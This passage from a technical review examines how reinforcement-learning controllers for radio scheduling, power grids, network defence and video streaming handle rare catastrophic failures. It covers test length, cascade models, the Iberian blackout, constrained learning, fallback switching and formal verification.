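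The URLLC target in this November 2026 study is much looser than 99.999%, allowing up to 5% of packets to miss a 5-millisecond deadline. The model omits decoding errors, so the results reflect only how well the controller schedules traffic. The new method missed 1.35% of deadlines, compared with 3.73% for the best alternatives, which were two fixed schedulers.

Hussain and colleagues include several CVaR terms in the training objective. The main one for URLLC averages the miss rates of the worst-served third of users (two of the six) in each second. Over the worst tenth of runs, these terms did not protect the worst-served user, who missed 24.5% of deadlines with all the terms and 15.1% without any. When URLLC traffic bursts were 50% heavier, the overall miss rate was 11.5% with the terms and 8.0% without them.

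Competition between the two services probably explains much of this. Other CVaR terms protect the worst-served broadband users, and improving their service takes radio resources that URLLC also uses. In a smaller test, removing only the broadband terms reduced URLLC misses from 2.6% to 2.1%, while removing only the URLLC terms raised them to 3.6%. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because each version had ten trained models and results varied widely between them. A later section describes a network experiment in which a CVaR objective increased the rate of catastrophes.

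The fixed rule had a larger effect. When Hussain and colleagues switched it off, URLLC misses rose from 2.6% to 7.1%. The rule uses recent prediction errors to add a safety margin to predicted traffic, so that the total should cover actual demand in 90% of the 10-millisecond intervals. It covered demand in 90.6% of intervals overall, but in only 72.3% of those at the start of traffic bursts, when URLLC users most needed the margin.

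### Were the tests long enough?

By the rule of three, 300,000 independent packets without a failure support a reliability of at least 99.999% with 95% confidence. Sending them takes five minutes at one packet per millisecond. The target failure probability for some URLLC applications is one in a billion. Supporting that target with the same confidence would take three billion packets without a failure, or about 35 days at that rate.

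The million steps in the factory tests are weaker evidence for a target of 0.00001 than they seem. With slots of 71 microseconds, they cover only 71 seconds of operation, and they are far from independent because each interfering message lasts ten steps. If a typical long outage also lasts ten steps, it contributes five steps beyond the limit. The 40 steps beyond the limit under maximum resources would then come from only eight outages, giving a relative standard error of about 35%. SAC's 96 steps would come from about 19 outages, with an error of about 23%.

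That is enough to show that SAC performs much better than A2C or random allocation, but not to measure SAC's failure rate precisely. Averaging over 20 trained models helps less than it would if each had run on a different sequence of channel conditions, because all of them ran on the same one. Under weaker interference, retrained SAC models exceeded the limit on only a few steps in a million, and those steps could all belong to a single outage.

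Salehi and colleagues used even less evidence to choose which models to test. During training, they evaluated each model on two episodes of 1,000 steps and kept the version with the highest average reward. At SAC's final rate, 2,000 steps contain on average only 0.2 steps with more than five outages in a row, so the selection depended almost entirely on energy use and availability.

Each test of the shared cell lasted six seconds. Based on the stated traffic settings, a run contains about 64,000 URLLC packets. That is enough to measure a miss rate of 1% or 5%, but not one of 0.001%, because at that rate most runs would contain no misses. All 40 test environments together would contain about 2.5 million packets, but misses tend to cluster in traffic bursts, and the 40 runs contain only about 4,800 bursts. If none of those bursts caused a miss, the rule of three would show only that fewer than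 one burst in 1,600 does.

Longer simulations are the simplest remedy for both studies. The shared-cell simulator also records each packet's delay, so its users could fit a tail to the delays and learn from packets that narrowly met their deadlines. Because delays cluster, they would fit only the longest delay in each burst. Using the top 10% of the 4,800 bursts would give ξ a standard error of about 0.05. In the earlier delay example, that would narrow the range for the delay exceeded once in 100,000 from 10–30 milliseconds to about 12–20.

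## Power grids and cascading blackouts

When a power line fails, its power moves at once onto the remaining lines and may overload them, whereas the failure of one radio link usually leaves other links working. A cascading failure is a chain in which one component's failure overloads others, which then fail too. A grid controller's actions change the probability of a cascade because they affect how much power each line is carrying when something breaks.

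### How one failed line overloads others

Every transmission line has a thermal limit. As van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai explain in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an overloaded line heats up and may sag dangerously close to the ground or damage other equipment. It is often better to disconnect the line before that happens. Operators cannot choose the route power takes, because physics determines how it divides among the lines. They therefore follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single element.

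Suppose three identical lines supply a city, each with a limit of 100 MW.

| Power sent to the city | Load on each of three lines | Load on each of two lines | Load on one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 MW | 60 MW | 90 MW | 180 MW |
| 240 MW | 80 MW | 120 MW | 240 MW |

All three lines are within their limits in both cases, but only the 180 MW transfer satisfies the N-1 rule. Under the rule, the operator can send at most 200 MW.

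Now suppose that each line fails spontaneously with probability 0.001 a day. At 180 MW, the city loses its supply only if two lines fail on the same day, which happens about once in 900 years. At 240 MW, a single failure overloads both remaining lines by 20%. *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a cascade model in which a line with a 20% overload trips with probability 0.4. At least one of the two lines then trips with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, and if the other is still working, it carries 240% of its limit and is certain to trip too. The city therefore has a blackout about once in 520 days, which is about 640 times as often as at 180 MW.

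REASA's weights do not work when the probability of a blackout depends on the policy. A designer could instead apply importance sampling to the spontaneous line failures, which do not depend on the policy, and then simulate the physics to determine whether a cascade follows. The grid studies below mostly make failures more common without reweighting them.

A controller can also relieve an overload by changing the grid's layout. Suppose line A conducts twice as readily as lines B and C and has a limit of 80 MW, while the others keep their limit of 100 MW. If the three lines carry 180 MW in total, A carries 90 MW and the others carry 45 MW each, so A is overloaded. If the controller disconnects A, the other two lines carry 90 MW each, which is within their limits. But losing either one would then put all 180 MW on the other.

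### The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

In 2019, the French transmission operator RTE launched a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. Contestants train controllers in Grid2Op, an open-source simulator that advances in five-minute steps. The state includes the grid's layout, the flow on every line, and the current generation and consumption. A line's loading is its flow divided by its limit.

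The controller can connect or disconnect a line, change generator output or, on some grids, use batteries. It can also split a substation by dividing the attached lines, generators and customers between two separate conductors (busbars). Changing the layout costs almost nothing, whereas changing a generator's output means compensating its owner. By default, the controller may alter only one substation and one line per step.

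A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects automatically. If any generator or group of customers loses its connection, the simulator declares a blackout and ends the episode, and the controller loses all later rewards. At a discount factor of 0.99, that loss equals 100 steps of normal reward, or about eight hours of operation. Unless the designer adds a separate penalty, a blackout therefore counts for far less in training than the harm it would cause in reality.

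Van der Sar and colleagues describe how the task grew harder.

| Edition | Substations | Main addition | Winning approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 | Changes of layout only | Two deep reinforcement learning entries |
| Spring 2020 | 36 | Planned maintenance | Learned choice of a target layout |
| Summer 2020 | 36 and 118 | Attacks on lines, or more renewable energy | Learned proposals, checked by simulation |
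| 2021 | 36 | Alarms to a human operator | Expert rules, learned proposals and emergency actions |
| 2022 | 118 | Batteries and very little fossil fuel | Tree search and optimised generation |
| 2023 | 118 | Repeat of the 2022 task | PPO and optimised generation |

The attacks come from an opponent, a program that disconnects lines at random. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (De Mol, Viebahn and colleagues, 2025) uses an opponent that picks from four lines on a 14-substation grid. Each attack lasts four hours, and attacks come about 12 hours apart, or around 56 times in a 28-day scenario. This makes failures common, as a proposal distribution does in importance sampling, but nobody reweights the results to match the real failure rate. The controller is therefore trained for a grid where lines fail about twice a day. That does little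 harm when precautions are nearly free, but it could make a controller spend too much on changing the output of generators.

### Why the winners combined learning with simulation and rules

The number of possible configurations makes pure trial and error difficult. A substation with n attached elements, m of which are not lines, has 2^(n−1) − (2^m − 1) usable configurations. A substation with five elements, two of them not lines, has 13 configurations, while one with 17 elements has about 65,000. The 36-substation grid has 66,810 actions that set a substation's configuration.

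The Baidu team that won both tracks in summer 2020 trained a neural network to propose a short list of actions. Their controller then simulated each one and chose the action with the lowest risk, based on the resulting line loads. The short list saves computing time, and the simulation screens out actions that would cause immediate trouble. The simulation covers only one step, so the policy still has to learn from experience how an action will affect the controller's options hours later.

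Most later entries also followed expert rules, such as reconnecting a line as soon as possible and restoring the original layout when the grid was safe. They acted only when some line's loading passed a threshold, usually between 0.9 and 1. Doing nothing is generally best below that threshold, so the learner can concentrate on the stressed states. De Mol and colleagues add up the rewards from the steps below the threshold and credit them to the last action, so normal operation still counts in training, as it would not if the learner trained on critical samples alone.

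In the three-line example, a controller with a threshold of 0.95 does nothing at 240 MW, because each line is at 80% of its limit. Losing any line could black out the city, but the controller reacts only after the loss. Some teams therefore check actions against possible outages. One team added such a check to the second-placed entry from the 2020 robustness track, testing candidate actions together with the loss of individual lines, and raised its score from 46.9 to 49.1. Part of this gain may come from another change, a rule that restores the original layout.

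The organisers' expert system scored about 25. According to *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021), about 15 participants beat that score on the robustness track, and about half as many did so on the adaptability track, which used the larger grid. Four of the top five entries on each track used reinforcement learning. In 2022, however, the second- and third-placed entries searched through actions without a learned policy, and the second-placed team had tried reinforcement learning without getting better results.

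### Stopping a cascade that has begun

Two studies from 2025 start with a grid that has already had its first failure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation* (Meng, Xu and Zhu, 2025) covers disasters that strike in stages, such as an earthquake followed by an aftershock. Each stage removes a line and may start a cascade. Between stages, the controller sets the output of every generator. Meng and colleagues trained the controller for 300 episodes of up to three stages, then tested it on 1,000 more and measured the share in which the grid survived.

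| Method | 14-bus grid | 118-bus grid |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | 95.5% | 97.8% |
| All generators at half power | 85.6% | 97.0% |
| All generators at full power | 93.3% | 8.4% |
| Random output | 52.0% | 51.7% |

A bus is a connection point in the grid. On the larger grid, the controller barely beats running every generator at half power. If both figures come from 1,000 episodes, the difference of 0.8 percentage points is only slightly larger than its standard error of 0.7. Meng and colleagues also report that most of the controller's actions are similar, so it may have learned little more than a good fixed setting for each grid.

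After each round of failures, Zhou and colleagues let the controller disconnect one line or do nothing. Their method extends the influence graph, a model of how one line's failure affects the chance that others will fail. The original model considers only the latest round of failures, and they expand the state to include all earlier failures and the loading of every line. PPO learned faster when training started from a policy that nearly always does nothing than from a random start.

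Tests on 1,000 simulated cascades on each of two grids, with 14 and 118 buses, compared the controller with doing nothing. On the larger grid, the controller clearly reduced the number of cascade rounds and failed lines, but only slightly reduced unserved demand. This is because the reward subtracts about 1 for each failed line but only 0.3 for cutting off 30% of the remaining demand. A separate penalty of 100 applies when the power-flow calculation finds no solution, which counts as a system failure in the model. A designer who cares mainly about customers would have to give unserved demand more weight.

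Every cascade on the 118-bus grid starts with two to four lines already out of service, so the policy covers only how to respond after lines fail, as with the damage-control objective of Bhatnagar and colleagues. It can't be used to judge whether the operator should have sent less power beforehand.

### Screening actions by predicted overload

Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, replace most of the simulation with a prediction. Their April 2026 controller works in these steps:

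1. Do nothing until the highest line loading passes a threshold.
2. For every permitted action a, use a neural network to predict the highest loading ρ̂(a) at the next step.
3. Keep the K actions with the lowest predictions.
4. Choose among them with probability proportional to exp(ℓ(a) − βρ̂(a)/τ), where ℓ(a) is the learned policy's score.

The constants β and τ set how strongly the predicted loading affects an action's probability. If β = 1 and τ = 0.1, raising an action's predicted loading by 0.1 makes it less likely by a factor of e (about 2.7). Dogoulis and Cordy train the predictor on simulated actions, then train the policy with PPO.

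Each method was tested on five unseen weeks per grid. On the two smaller grids, the strongest alternative simulates every action one step ahead. On the 118-substation grid, the strongest alternative is LJN, a version of the 2023 competition winner that changes only the grid's layout.

| Substations | Reward, PPO alone | Reward, new controller | Reward, strongest alternative | Time per step, new controller | Time per step, strongest alternative |
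|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 106,856 | 127,823 | 127,823 | 0.03 ms | 0.19 ms |
| 36 | 120,541 | 149,963 | 158,549 | 0.9 ms | 184 ms |
| 118 | 23,831 | 84,644 | 137,421 | 32 ms | 81 ms |

On the largest grid, an opponent can attack up to three lines at once. Over a 168-hour week, PPO alone kept that grid running for an average of 9 hours, the new controller for 36 and LJN for 60. Dogoulis and Cordy attribute part of the gap to their limit of one change per step, although the benchmark allows several. The averages are also uncertain because each covers only five episodes. A single episode that survives the whole week adds about 34 hours to the average, more than the 24-hour difference between the new controller and LJN.

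All these computing times are far shorter than the five minutes that each step represents. The new controller's speed would matter more if it had to check every action against the loss of every line, which would multiply the work about sixtyfold on the 36-substation grid. It currently measures risk by the highest loading at the next step, which does not show whether the grid could survive another failure.

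### Adding capacity before anything fails

A planner can also prevent cascades by adding spare capacity in the right places. Irsoy, Akoglu and Yagan (August 2026) do this with a method called *TANGCO*. In their model, a node fails when its load exceeds its capacity, and its load is then split equally among its working neighbours. A neural network distributes a fixed budget of spare capacity over the nodes. It starts from a simple rule and learns corrections to it by policy gradient.

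The score is the average fraction of nodes that survive when 0% to 50% of nodes, chosen at random, fail at the start. TANGCO beat the best of four hand-designed rules in all 450 tests on artificial networks and in 40 of 45 on real ones. On a map of the western US power grid, with a medium budget and fairly even loads, it raised the score from 0.022 to 0.034. A version trained only on artificial networks reached 0.042.

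These are large relative gains, but the grid remains fragile. If it collapsed all at once, the three scores would correspond to collapse when about 1.1%, 1.7% and 2.1% of the nodes fail. With the tightest budget, TANGCO gained almost nothing on the US grid under two of three load patterns, because no allocation prevented collapse when even 1% of nodes failed. The model also simplifies the physics by assuming that the power from a failed line divides equally among its neighbours, which does not happen in a real grid.

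Irsoy and colleagues train only on failure sizes in the range where the network, under the starting rule, goes from surviving to collapsing. The network survives smaller failures under almost any allocation and larger ones under almost none, so those sizes add noise without helping to compare allocations. Leaving them out changes every allocation's score by about the same amount and hardly affects the ranking. However, a much better allocation might begin to collapse at sizes outside this range.

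Importance sampling would also concentrate on the informative sizes, but it would then restore their real frequencies, whereas TANGCO gives every size in the range the same weight. This can change which allocation looks best, as in this example with two allocations:

| Nodes that fail at the start | Share of real incidents | Survival under A | Survival under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 95% | 80% |
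| 2% | 9% | 90% | 80% |
| 3% | 1% | 0% | 80% |

With equal weights, B averages 80% and A 62%, but weighting by the real frequencies raises A's average to 94% and leaves B's at 80%. A planner who runs equal numbers of simulations can get the real average by multiplying the three results by 2.7, 0.27 and 0.03 before averaging them. Equal weights make sense when nobody knows the frequencies or when the planner wants protection against large failures, but the resulting score is not an expected loss.

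### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

All these simulators model overload, but the most severe European blackout in over 20 years, in continental Spain and Portugal, had a different mechanism. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, describes it as the first blackout of its kind caused by overvoltage.

Alternating current involves reactive power, which flows back and forth without delivering energy but strongly affects voltage. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce more of it than they absorb, which raises the voltage. Generators and devices called shunt reactors can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power.

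On the day of the blackout, operators took measures to damp oscillations in the grid. The measures worked, but they also reduced the load on the lines and so raised the voltage, which still stayed within its operating range. Then generators began to disconnect:

- At 12:32:57, 355 MW disconnected in Granada.
- At 12:33:16, another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz.
- At 12:33:17, another 928 MW disconnected across five provinces.
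- By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. Many renewable plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output and did not respond to voltage. Operators had to switch the shunt reactors by hand. About 58% of reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. Automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers to balance supply and demand, could not stop the collapse and can even raise the voltage by lightening the load on the lines.

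Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that operators' calculations had shown the system was N-1 secure throughout that morning, meaning it could withstand the loss of any one element. This check did not protect the grid from a chain of generators disconnecting for the same reason.

The simulators in these studies do not contain this mechanism. According to van der Sar and colleagues, the competition environment handles voltage control itself, so controllers never have to learn it. Meng and colleagues calculate voltages, but their model, like that of Zhou and colleagues, trips only overloaded lines. TANGCO does not model voltages. An opponent that attacks lines would not start such a cascade either, because the cascade began with generators.

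The timescale is also wrong. The lines to France were lost 24 seconds after the first of these disconnections, which is less than a tenth of one Grid2Op time step. Zhou and colleagues designed their controller for the 10 to 20 minutes that typically separate rounds of line failures in historical records.

The usual measures of danger would have been misleading in Spain, where lower line loading helped to raise the voltage. Dogoulis and Cordy count a fall in the highest line loading as a fall in risk, and de Mol and colleagues reward the controller for keeping flows far below their limits.

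Overload cascades remain a threat. Meng and colleagues cite the blackout in Ecuador on 19 June 2024, which began with the failure of one transmission line and affected about 18 million people. A controller trained on overloads could help with such events. Training one for an event like the Iberian blackout would require a simulator with generators that disconnect at high voltage, time steps much shorter than a second, and actions that control reactive power. Conventional engineering may be the quicker remedy, since ENTSO-E (2026) recommends solutions that operators and generators can already deploy.

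### Advising operators or acting alone

The learned controllers that grid operators and developers have described publicly advise people and do not switch transmission equipment themselves. NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, found partly developed tools for optimising grid layout in operation at 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States. These tools support control-room staff, and NESO considers the technology early-stage. Its count covers automated tools in general, so it does not show how many use reinforcement learning.

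In September 2026, the open-source energy organisation LF Energy (2026) presented reinforcement learning agents that suggest changes to the grid's layout after a failure. Their developers trained them on a benchmark network, and LF Energy described them as a decision-support tool. At the Dutch transmission operator TenneT, researchers are developing a control room that combines human and computer intelligence. One of their academic partners told VU Amsterdam that humans still make the decisions.

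Operators may also reject a layout that looks good in a simulator. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed proposed layouts to operators and asked whether they would switch to them and, if not, why. The researchers turned the answers into constraints for future optimisation tools. These constraints can cover practical objections that a simulator omits, but only those that an operator thinks to raise.

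## Network controllers held to safety limits

In a grid simulator, the designer has to decide how heavily to penalise a blackout. An expected-cost constraint replaces the penalty with a limit, which operators can usually state and audit more easily. For example, a security team may know that it can tolerate 50 server reinstallations during an incident without knowing how many points of reward each one is worth.

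A limit also has the disadvantage that, once the policy is within the limit, the learner gets no reward for reducing the harm further, whereas under a penalty it always does.

### Turning a limit into a price

The standard way to enforce an expected-cost constraint is the Lagrangian method, which charges the policy a price λ for each unit of cost and adjusts that price during training. If J_r is the expected reward, J_c the expected cost and d the limit, the learner maximises

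J_r − λ(J_c − d)

and repeats these steps:

1. Simulate a batch of episodes and calculate their average cost Ĵ_c.
2. Update the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost.
3. Update the price: λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĵ_c − d)), where η is a small step size.

The price rises while the policy is over the limit and falls, at most to zero, while the policy is under it.

Suppose plan A earns a reward of 10 with a penalty of 4, plan B earns 6 with a penalty of 1, and the limit on the average penalty is 2. The two plans score equally when λ, the weight on the penalty, is 4/3. Below that value the learner chooses A, which raises λ, and above it the learner chooses B, which lowers λ. The best policy within the limit uses A a third of the time. The learner may instead swing between the two plans, and if training stops while it is choosing A, the final policy breaks the limit.

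So the Lagrangian method does put a price on harm, but the designer chooses the limit and the algorithm finds the price.

Suppose a limit caps the average cost at 25 per episode. A steady policy incurs a cost of 20 in every episode. A risky policy incurs no cost in 999 episodes out of 1,000 and a cost of 20,000 in the other, so its average is also 20 and it satisfies the limit equally well.

The multiplier λ also responds badly to the risky policy. With batches of eight episodes and η = 0.01, 99.2% of batches contain no disaster, and each of these lowers λ by 0.25. A batch with one disaster has an average cost of 2,500 and raises λ by about 25. It takes 99 batches without a disaster for λ to return to zero, and the next disaster comes after about 125 on average. λ is therefore highest just after a disaster and has often fallen to zero by the time the next one occurs.

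### Agents that defend a company network

*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, June 2026) applied the method to CAGE Challenge 4, a simulator in which five software agents defend a company network. Each episode lasts 500 steps. A scripted attacker starts with access to a contractor's part of the network and tries to reach the zones that run the company's main operations. The agents see only alerts from their own areas. They can investigate, remove malicious software, block traffic or restore a machine by reinstalling it, which takes it offline.

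Silva set per-episode limits of 50 restores, 10 restores without a visible alert, and 20 firewall changes. Silva counts an episode as catastrophic if its mean alert level exceeds 8, treating this as a sign that the attacker has compromised many machines in a coordinated way.

| Agent | Episodes | Catastrophe rate | Mean return | Mean return, worst 10% | Restores per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
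| Plain baseline | 200 | 0.015 | −3,937 | −6,226 | 316 |
| CVaR objective | 100 | 0.090 | −5,131 | −6,509 | 430 |
| Constrained | 600 | 0.000 | −6,992 | −9,694 | 16 |
| Random actions | 140 | 0.107 | −5,149 | −6,737 | 426 |
| No action | 140 | 0.000 | −6,792 | −8,984 | 0 |

The constrained agent exceeded 50 restores in only two of its 600 episodes, while every learned agent without constraints exceeded 50 in every episode. A fixed rule helped by blocking further restores once the agents had used up the budget. But the constrained agent's average return was about 3,000 points worse than the plain baseline's, and its return in the worst tenth of episodes was about 3,500 points worse.

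The constrained agent's catastrophe rate of zero is harder to interpret, because none of the three limits applies to catastrophes. An agent that did nothing also had no catastrophes, and its average and tail returns were better. An unopposed attacker should compromise more machines, so the mean alert level may be a poor measure of how much of the network the attacker controls.

The agent with a CVaR objective had six times the plain baseline's catastrophe rate. But it performed about the same as the agent that picks actions at random on every measure in the table, so it had probably learned very little. The episode counts appear to be training lengths as well, which would mean it trained on half as many episodes as the plain baseline. It also learns only from the worst tenth of each batch, with a minimum of one episode. With batches of eight, 100 episodes would provide about 12 updates, each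 from a single episode. Silva also attributes the result to a shortage of varied episodes. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that optimizing CVaR makes catastrophes more likely.

Six hundred episodes without a catastrophe are compatible with a true rate of up to one in 200, by the rule of three. At one such attack a day, that rate would mean almost two catastrophes a year. Two longer training runs added another 600 episodes without a catastrophe, lowering the bound to one in 400. An agent with the same kind of neural network but no constraints had catastrophes in 3.5% of its first 600 episodes and 6.3% of the next 600, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But nearly all this evidence comes from five training runs against one scripted attacker, and the bound does not apply to attackers who behave differently.

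An average can hide violations, as it did for Silva's most elaborate agent. This agent, which combines the constraints with a CVaR term and several other safety features, averaged 48.2 restores per episode, just within the limit of 50, but exceeded the limit in 13.8% of episodes. It also had the worst tail return in the study, −11,074. The printed formula subtracts the CVaR term instead of adding it. With batches of eight, this gives the worst episode 10% less weight instead of more, although the code may differ from the formula.

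### Comparing the whole distribution of costs

Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, use the term "expectation myopia" for the way an average limit can conceal rare disasters. Their July 2026 method compares the whole distribution of episode costs with a safe reference:

1. Run a batch of episodes, divide each episode's cost by the limit, and count anything above 1 as 1.
2. Measure the departure D of these costs from the reference.
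3. Calculate U = R + cD, where R is the risk of the reference itself and c is a weight that sets how cautious the test is.
4. If U is within a chosen risk budget, update the policy to increase reward. Otherwise, update it only to reduce cost.

Reward and safety therefore never compete within a single update, as they do in the Lagrangian method.

The reference specifies a share of episodes with zero cost, a share at or above the limit, and a smooth curve for the costs in between. D increases if the batch has too few zero-cost episodes, too many violations, or costs that do not fit the curve. Having fewer violations than the reference does not increase D.

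To check the fit to the curve, SteinGate uses a Stein discrepancy, which needs only the sampled costs and the slope of the logarithm of the reference density p. If a smooth function f is zero at both ends of the range, the average of

f′(x) + f(x)(log p)′(x)

under p is zero. The default curve is proportional to x(1 − x)⁴. With f = x(1 − x), the expression becomes 2 − 7x, which averages zero only if the mean cost is 2/7 of the limit. With f = x²(1 − x), it becomes 3x − 8x², which also depends on how spread out the costs are. The discrepancy takes the largest departure from zero over a whole family of such functions, so it can detect a change in shape even when the mean stays the same.

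Chemingui and colleagues tested SteinGate on simulated robots with a cost limit of 25 per episode. They compared it with CPO, which limits the average cost, and EVO, which fits the tail with extreme value theory. Each cell gives the share of episodes within the limit during the last fifth of training, followed by the average return of those episodes.

| Task | CPO | EVO | SteinGate |
|---|---|---|---|
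| Point robot, reaching goals | 25.8%, 19.2 | 98.8%, 3.7 | 98.7%, 9.8 |
| Car, reaching goals | 25.7%, 22.9 | 99.7%, 3.2 | 99.8%, 12.7 |
| Point robot, circling | 77.5%, 47.2 | 99.0%, 44.3 | 99.2%, 46.2 |
| Car, circling | 57.8%, 18.2 | 99.5%, 15.6 | 99.7%, 16.8 |

SteinGate was about as safe as EVO and earned more reward, especially in the goal tasks. Part of the difference in reward may come from EVO's settings, some of which Chemingui and colleagues had to choose because the released code does not specify them. The comparison with CPO does not test the problem of concealed disasters, because CPO exceeded the limit often, in 22% to 74% of episodes.

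SteinGate would probably miss the risky policy from the earlier example. Each check in the goal tasks uses 16 episodes, so a disaster that happens once in 1,000 episodes appears in 1.6% of checks. In the other checks, every cost is zero and the policy passes. When a disaster does appear, the clipping in step 1 treats a cost of 20,000 the same as a cost of 26.

The theoretical guarantee is also weak at this sample size. It holds with high probability and includes a margin for sampling error. With 16 episodes and δ = 0.05, the formula in the proof gives a margin of 0.77 for the shares of zero-cost and violating episodes, although a share can only lie between 0 and 1. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take about 96,000 episodes per check.

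Chemingui and colleagues treat the reference as a specification that the designer chooses. An operator could instead build one from the costs of past runs. Such a reference would reveal a change in ordinary costs, such as short delays becoming moderate, which might be an early sign of trouble before anything fails. But a reference from 1,000 past runs without a disaster is compatible with a disaster rate of up to 0.3%. If a new policy risks an event that never occurred in those runs, its costs look normal until the event happens. If the past runs did include disasters, a policy that causes them at the same rate would be acceptable under the reference.

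### Switching to a fallback controller

A controller can also monitor for unfamiliar conditions, which may appear before any harm does. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar tested this idea in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) on Pensieve, a learned controller that chooses the picture quality for each segment of an Internet video. Pensieve is rewarded for high quality and penalized when the video stalls or the quality keeps changing. The fallback controller chooses quality by a simple rule based on how much video the player has already downloaded.

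Rotman and colleagues used six sets of network conditions, two recorded on mobile networks in Norway and Belgium and four artificial. Pensieve always beat the simple rule when it was trained and tested under the same kind of conditions. In the 30 combinations where the training and test conditions differed, it usually did worse than the rule, and sometimes worse than choosing the video quality at random.

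They compared three warning signals:

- Unfamiliar conditions: a classifier trained on past network speeds labels the recent speeds as unusual.
- Disagreement about actions: five controllers, trained identically except for their random starting weights, recommend different choices.
- Disagreement about value: five networks trained to predict the controller's future reward give different answers.

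In the first version, the player switches to the simple rule after three unusual readings in a row. In the other two, it switches only after the disagreement has varied strongly for several steps. For a fair comparison, Rotman and colleagues set the thresholds so that all three versions performed equally well under familiar conditions.

All three signals improved Pensieve's average, median and worst results in the mismatched combinations. Detecting unfamiliar conditions gave the best average and worst-case results. Disagreement about value gave the best single result, since it lets Pensieve continue in unfamiliar conditions that it can handle. Disagreement about actions did much worse, with an average below that of random choices. Rotman and colleagues suggest that the five controllers had learned different but equally good policies, so the controllers would disagree even under familiar conditions,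 and the threshold had to be too tolerant to detect real problems.

Under familiar conditions, all three versions sometimes switched unnecessarily, so they did worse than Pensieve alone, though still better than the simple rule. If each reading had a 5% chance of looking unusual by accident, three independent readings in a row would all look unusual once in 8,000 decisions. But successive readings share most of their measurements, so false alarms are probably much more common. The first signal's classifier trains in under eight seconds, while each of the five controllers takes about eight hours.

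These experiments changed the network conditions for whole videos, which gave the detector time to react. Waiting for three segments of about four seconds each takes about 12 seconds. A viewer with enough video in the buffer may notice nothing, but a robot that needs a command every millisecond cannot wait that long. A fallback also has to work in the emergency itself, and a rule for choosing picture quality does not help if the cable has been cut.

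### Checking every possible input

Formal verification is another way around the shortage of rare examples. A program takes the trained neural network and a set of inputs, and either finds an input that produces a forbidden output or proves that none exists. The proof covers every input in the set, however improbable.

Eliyahu and colleagues introduced whiRL, a tool that applies formal verification to learned controllers in communication systems. It searched for violations within a fixed number of steps, so it could find faults but rarely prove there were none, because a real controller runs for far more steps than the tool could check. Amir, Schapira and Katz extended whiRL with k-induction in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). To prove that a controller eventually does something, the tool searches for k consecutive steps, starting from any state, in which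 the controller never does it. If no such sequence exists, the controller must do it at least once in every k steps, however long it runs.

They applied the tool to Aurora, a learned congestion controller that decides whether an Internet sender should speed up or slow down. Aurora bases each decision on 30 numbers, which describe delays and losses after its last ten decisions. They obtained three main results:

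- If conditions stay excellent, Aurora eventually raises its rate. The proof used k = 2 and took a few seconds.
- If conditions stay poor, Aurora eventually lowers its rate. The proof used k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours.
- Aurora sometimes lowers its rate under excellent conditions, which it should never do. Eliyahu and colleagues had already found this fault, and the new tool calculated an upper limit on the size of the unwanted decrease.

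Amir and colleagues also trained several copies of Aurora until they earned similar average rewards, then searched for poor network conditions in which each copy failed to slow down at the next step. Some copies failed only when the highest recent ratio of packets sent to packets received was at least twice the lowest. Others failed when the ratios passed a fixed value. Controllers with similar average rewards can therefore fail on different inputs, which a test of average reward alone will not reveal.

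Verification leaves the controller unchanged, so it does not reduce performance, but it does limit the controller's size. Aurora has one hidden layer of 48 units and about 1,500 parameters, while the verification tools of 2021 could not handle neural networks with millions. The proofs also cover only the properties an engineer has written down. For example, Aurora may satisfy "eventually lowers its rate" and still lose many packets before doing so.

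### What a formal guarantee covers

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) builds the safety guarantee into the controller, rather than verifying it after training, by giving the controller a fallback that is always available. The method starts from a small set of states in which a simple controller provably keeps the system safe. Reinforcement learning then trains a backup policy to reach that set quickly. A second policy learns the task, and its last layer replaces each proposed action with the nearest one that still lets the backup policy reach the set. The backup policy needs no separate proof, because the method simulates it from the current state before each action.

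In tests on a simulated vehicle that had to stay in its lane and a quadrotor flying a loop, the method had no safety violations and outperformed all the alternatives. The quadrotor's state has ten dimensions, which is large for provably safe learning but tiny compared with the state of a communication network.

The guarantee holds only if the designer knows the system's exact equations of motion and those equations contain no randomness. The system must also start in a state from which the backup works, and the controller must act often enough.

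A safety proof can be correct for its model and still may not protect a network if the model's equations no longer describe the link. Suppose a router's queue can hold 100 packets and now contains 60. The link forwards 10 packets per millisecond, and the sender's fallback is to stop sending, which takes 10 milliseconds to affect the queue. If the sender transmits 12 packets per millisecond, the queue grows to 80 before the stop takes effect, so that rate is safe, as is any rate up to 14. But if interference halves the link's speed, the queue needs room for 130 packets at the same sending rate, and the router drops 30 of them.

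A designer can protect against more failures by making weaker assumptions about the link. If the guarantee has to hold even when the link stops completely, the sender can send at most 4 packets per millisecond when 60 are in the queue, and this limit applies even when the link is working normally.

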